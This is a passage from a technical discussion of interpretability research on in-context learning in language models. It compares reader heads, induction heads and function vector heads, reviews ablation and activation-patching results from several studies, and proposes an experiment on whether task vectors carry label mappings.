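A global vector could also hold one part of the task while the label tokens hold another. *Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) separates the task schema, the kind of answer required, from binding, the particular answer that belongs to an input. One prompt pairs people's names with foods, and another pairs them with sports. The schema is "food" in the first and "sport" in the second, where the binding might connect Tim with basketball.

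When Kim copied the activations of late MLPs from a food prompt into a sport prompt, the model's predictions shifted towards food in every trial. To test binding, Kim copied the residual stream in layer 22 from a prompt that connects Tim with basketball into one that connects him with tennis. The model answered "basketball" in only 62% of cases. *Task Schema and Binding* reports that success was lower when the model already assigned the target a high probability.

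If this division applies to reviews, a global vector could specify that the answer is a label such as "foo" or "bar", and the label tokens could hold the examples that connect "foo" with praise.

However, the two percentages don't measure the same thing. Shifting the predictions towards food is much easier than producing one particular word, and Kim changed MLP outputs in one test and the whole residual stream in the other. A fairer comparison would use the same intervention in both tests and check whether the copied vector transfers the right category, the right word, or both.

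*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* similarly distinguishes task-recognition heads, which read the label tokens, from task-learning heads, which mostly read the query text. At first this looks like evidence against reader heads, because the task-learning heads are supposed to supply the mapping from texts to labels.

With arbitrary labels, though, the mapping exists only in the demonstrations. A head that attends to "The jokes fall flat" can extract the information that the review is a complaint, but not that the label for complaints is "bar", unless the representations of those words already contain information from the demonstrations. Some of the task-learning heads may therefore have the same function as the two heads in Qwen that encode the class of the query text. Reader heads could then be counted among the task-recognition heads because they attend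 to label tokens, even though they also select the right label. Averaging attention over all the label tokens can't separate these functions.

### Reader heads and function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the heads by induction score and by function vector score, and took the top 2% of each ranking. In seven of the models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5% to 15%. Function vector heads still typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, so the two scores were related.

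Yin and Steinhardt then replaced the outputs of selected heads with averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, particularly in larger models. When they left the top function vector heads intact, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still lowered accuracy considerably.

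This seems to favour the task-vector account, but that depends on what counts as an induction head, and studies select the heads they call induction heads in quite different ways.

| Heads | Study | Basis for selecting them |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Yin and Steinhardt | Attend to the token after an earlier match in a repeated string of random tokens |
| Induction heads | *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning* | Attend from the last colon to all the label tokens |
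| Function vector heads | Yin and Steinhardt | Average output restores the answer after the labels have been shuffled |
| Reader heads | Gao and Gao | Attend more to label tokens of the matching class |

A head that matches complaints with complaints might not respond to a repeated random string, so reader heads could have low induction scores. In Llama 3.2, the heads with high induction scores even keep some reader heads from attending to the labels. Yin and Steinhardt therefore give good evidence that literal copying contributes little to few-shot accuracy in larger models, but they did not test how much class matching contributes. Differing definitions of induction heads may also explain why *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* reports that removing the top induction heads greatly reduces accuracy. Its selection method favours heads that read labels, many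 of which also rank high for task recognition.

Reader heads could also have low function vector scores, because the score is designed to find heads whose output is useful for every query, and a reader is useful because its output changes with the query. Suppose a reader copies "foo" after praise and "bar" after complaints. Its average output over a balanced set of prompts supports both labels equally. Inserting this average into a shuffled prompt can make both labels more likely than other words, without favoring the correct one. Even this effect may be small, since the shuffled prompt already contains both labels.

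The two kinds of head may still have a common origin. Yin and Steinhardt found that, during training, many function vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head developed in the opposite direction. Gao and Gao found that OLMo-2 models learned to copy repeated labels before they learned to prefer labels of the matching class. In both studies, literal copying developed before a more abstract function. Tracking all the scores for the same heads during training could show whether some induction heads become readers while others become function vector heads.

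Gao and Gao connect the two lines of research more directly. They describe Qwen's query code as the same kind of object as a task or function vector, viewed from the heads that use it. The two are similar in some respects. A few heads write the code at the last position, and it acts by changing what later heads do. It also suits many of those later heads at once. For each later head, one can calculate the direction at the last position that would increase its match with one class of label token. Together, these directions account for 64% of the query code, compared with 4% for a random subspace of the same size.

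The query code represents the class of one query text, whereas a task vector has to work for all of them. The code is therefore closer to a search term than to a description of the task. If the code's value is +1 for praise and −1 for a complaint, its average over equal numbers of both is zero, so Todd and colleagues' averaging procedure would remove the information it carries. Copying the code from a prompt that ends with a complaint into one that ends with praise would make the components that read it look for the wrong label, which is how Gao and Gao found the code.

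One experiment could test whether the last position also holds the mapping between classes and arbitrary labels. Researchers could average the outputs of the function vector heads over many prompts that always label praise "foo" and complaints "bar", with query texts from both classes. Inserting this average into a prompt with no demonstrations should make the model answer "foo" or "bar". If the model also chose the right label for each review, the function vector would contain the mapping, and the model would need the label tokens only to build it. If the model's choice did not depend on the review, the vector would contain only the kind of answer to give, and the model would still have to read the label tokens to get the mapping.
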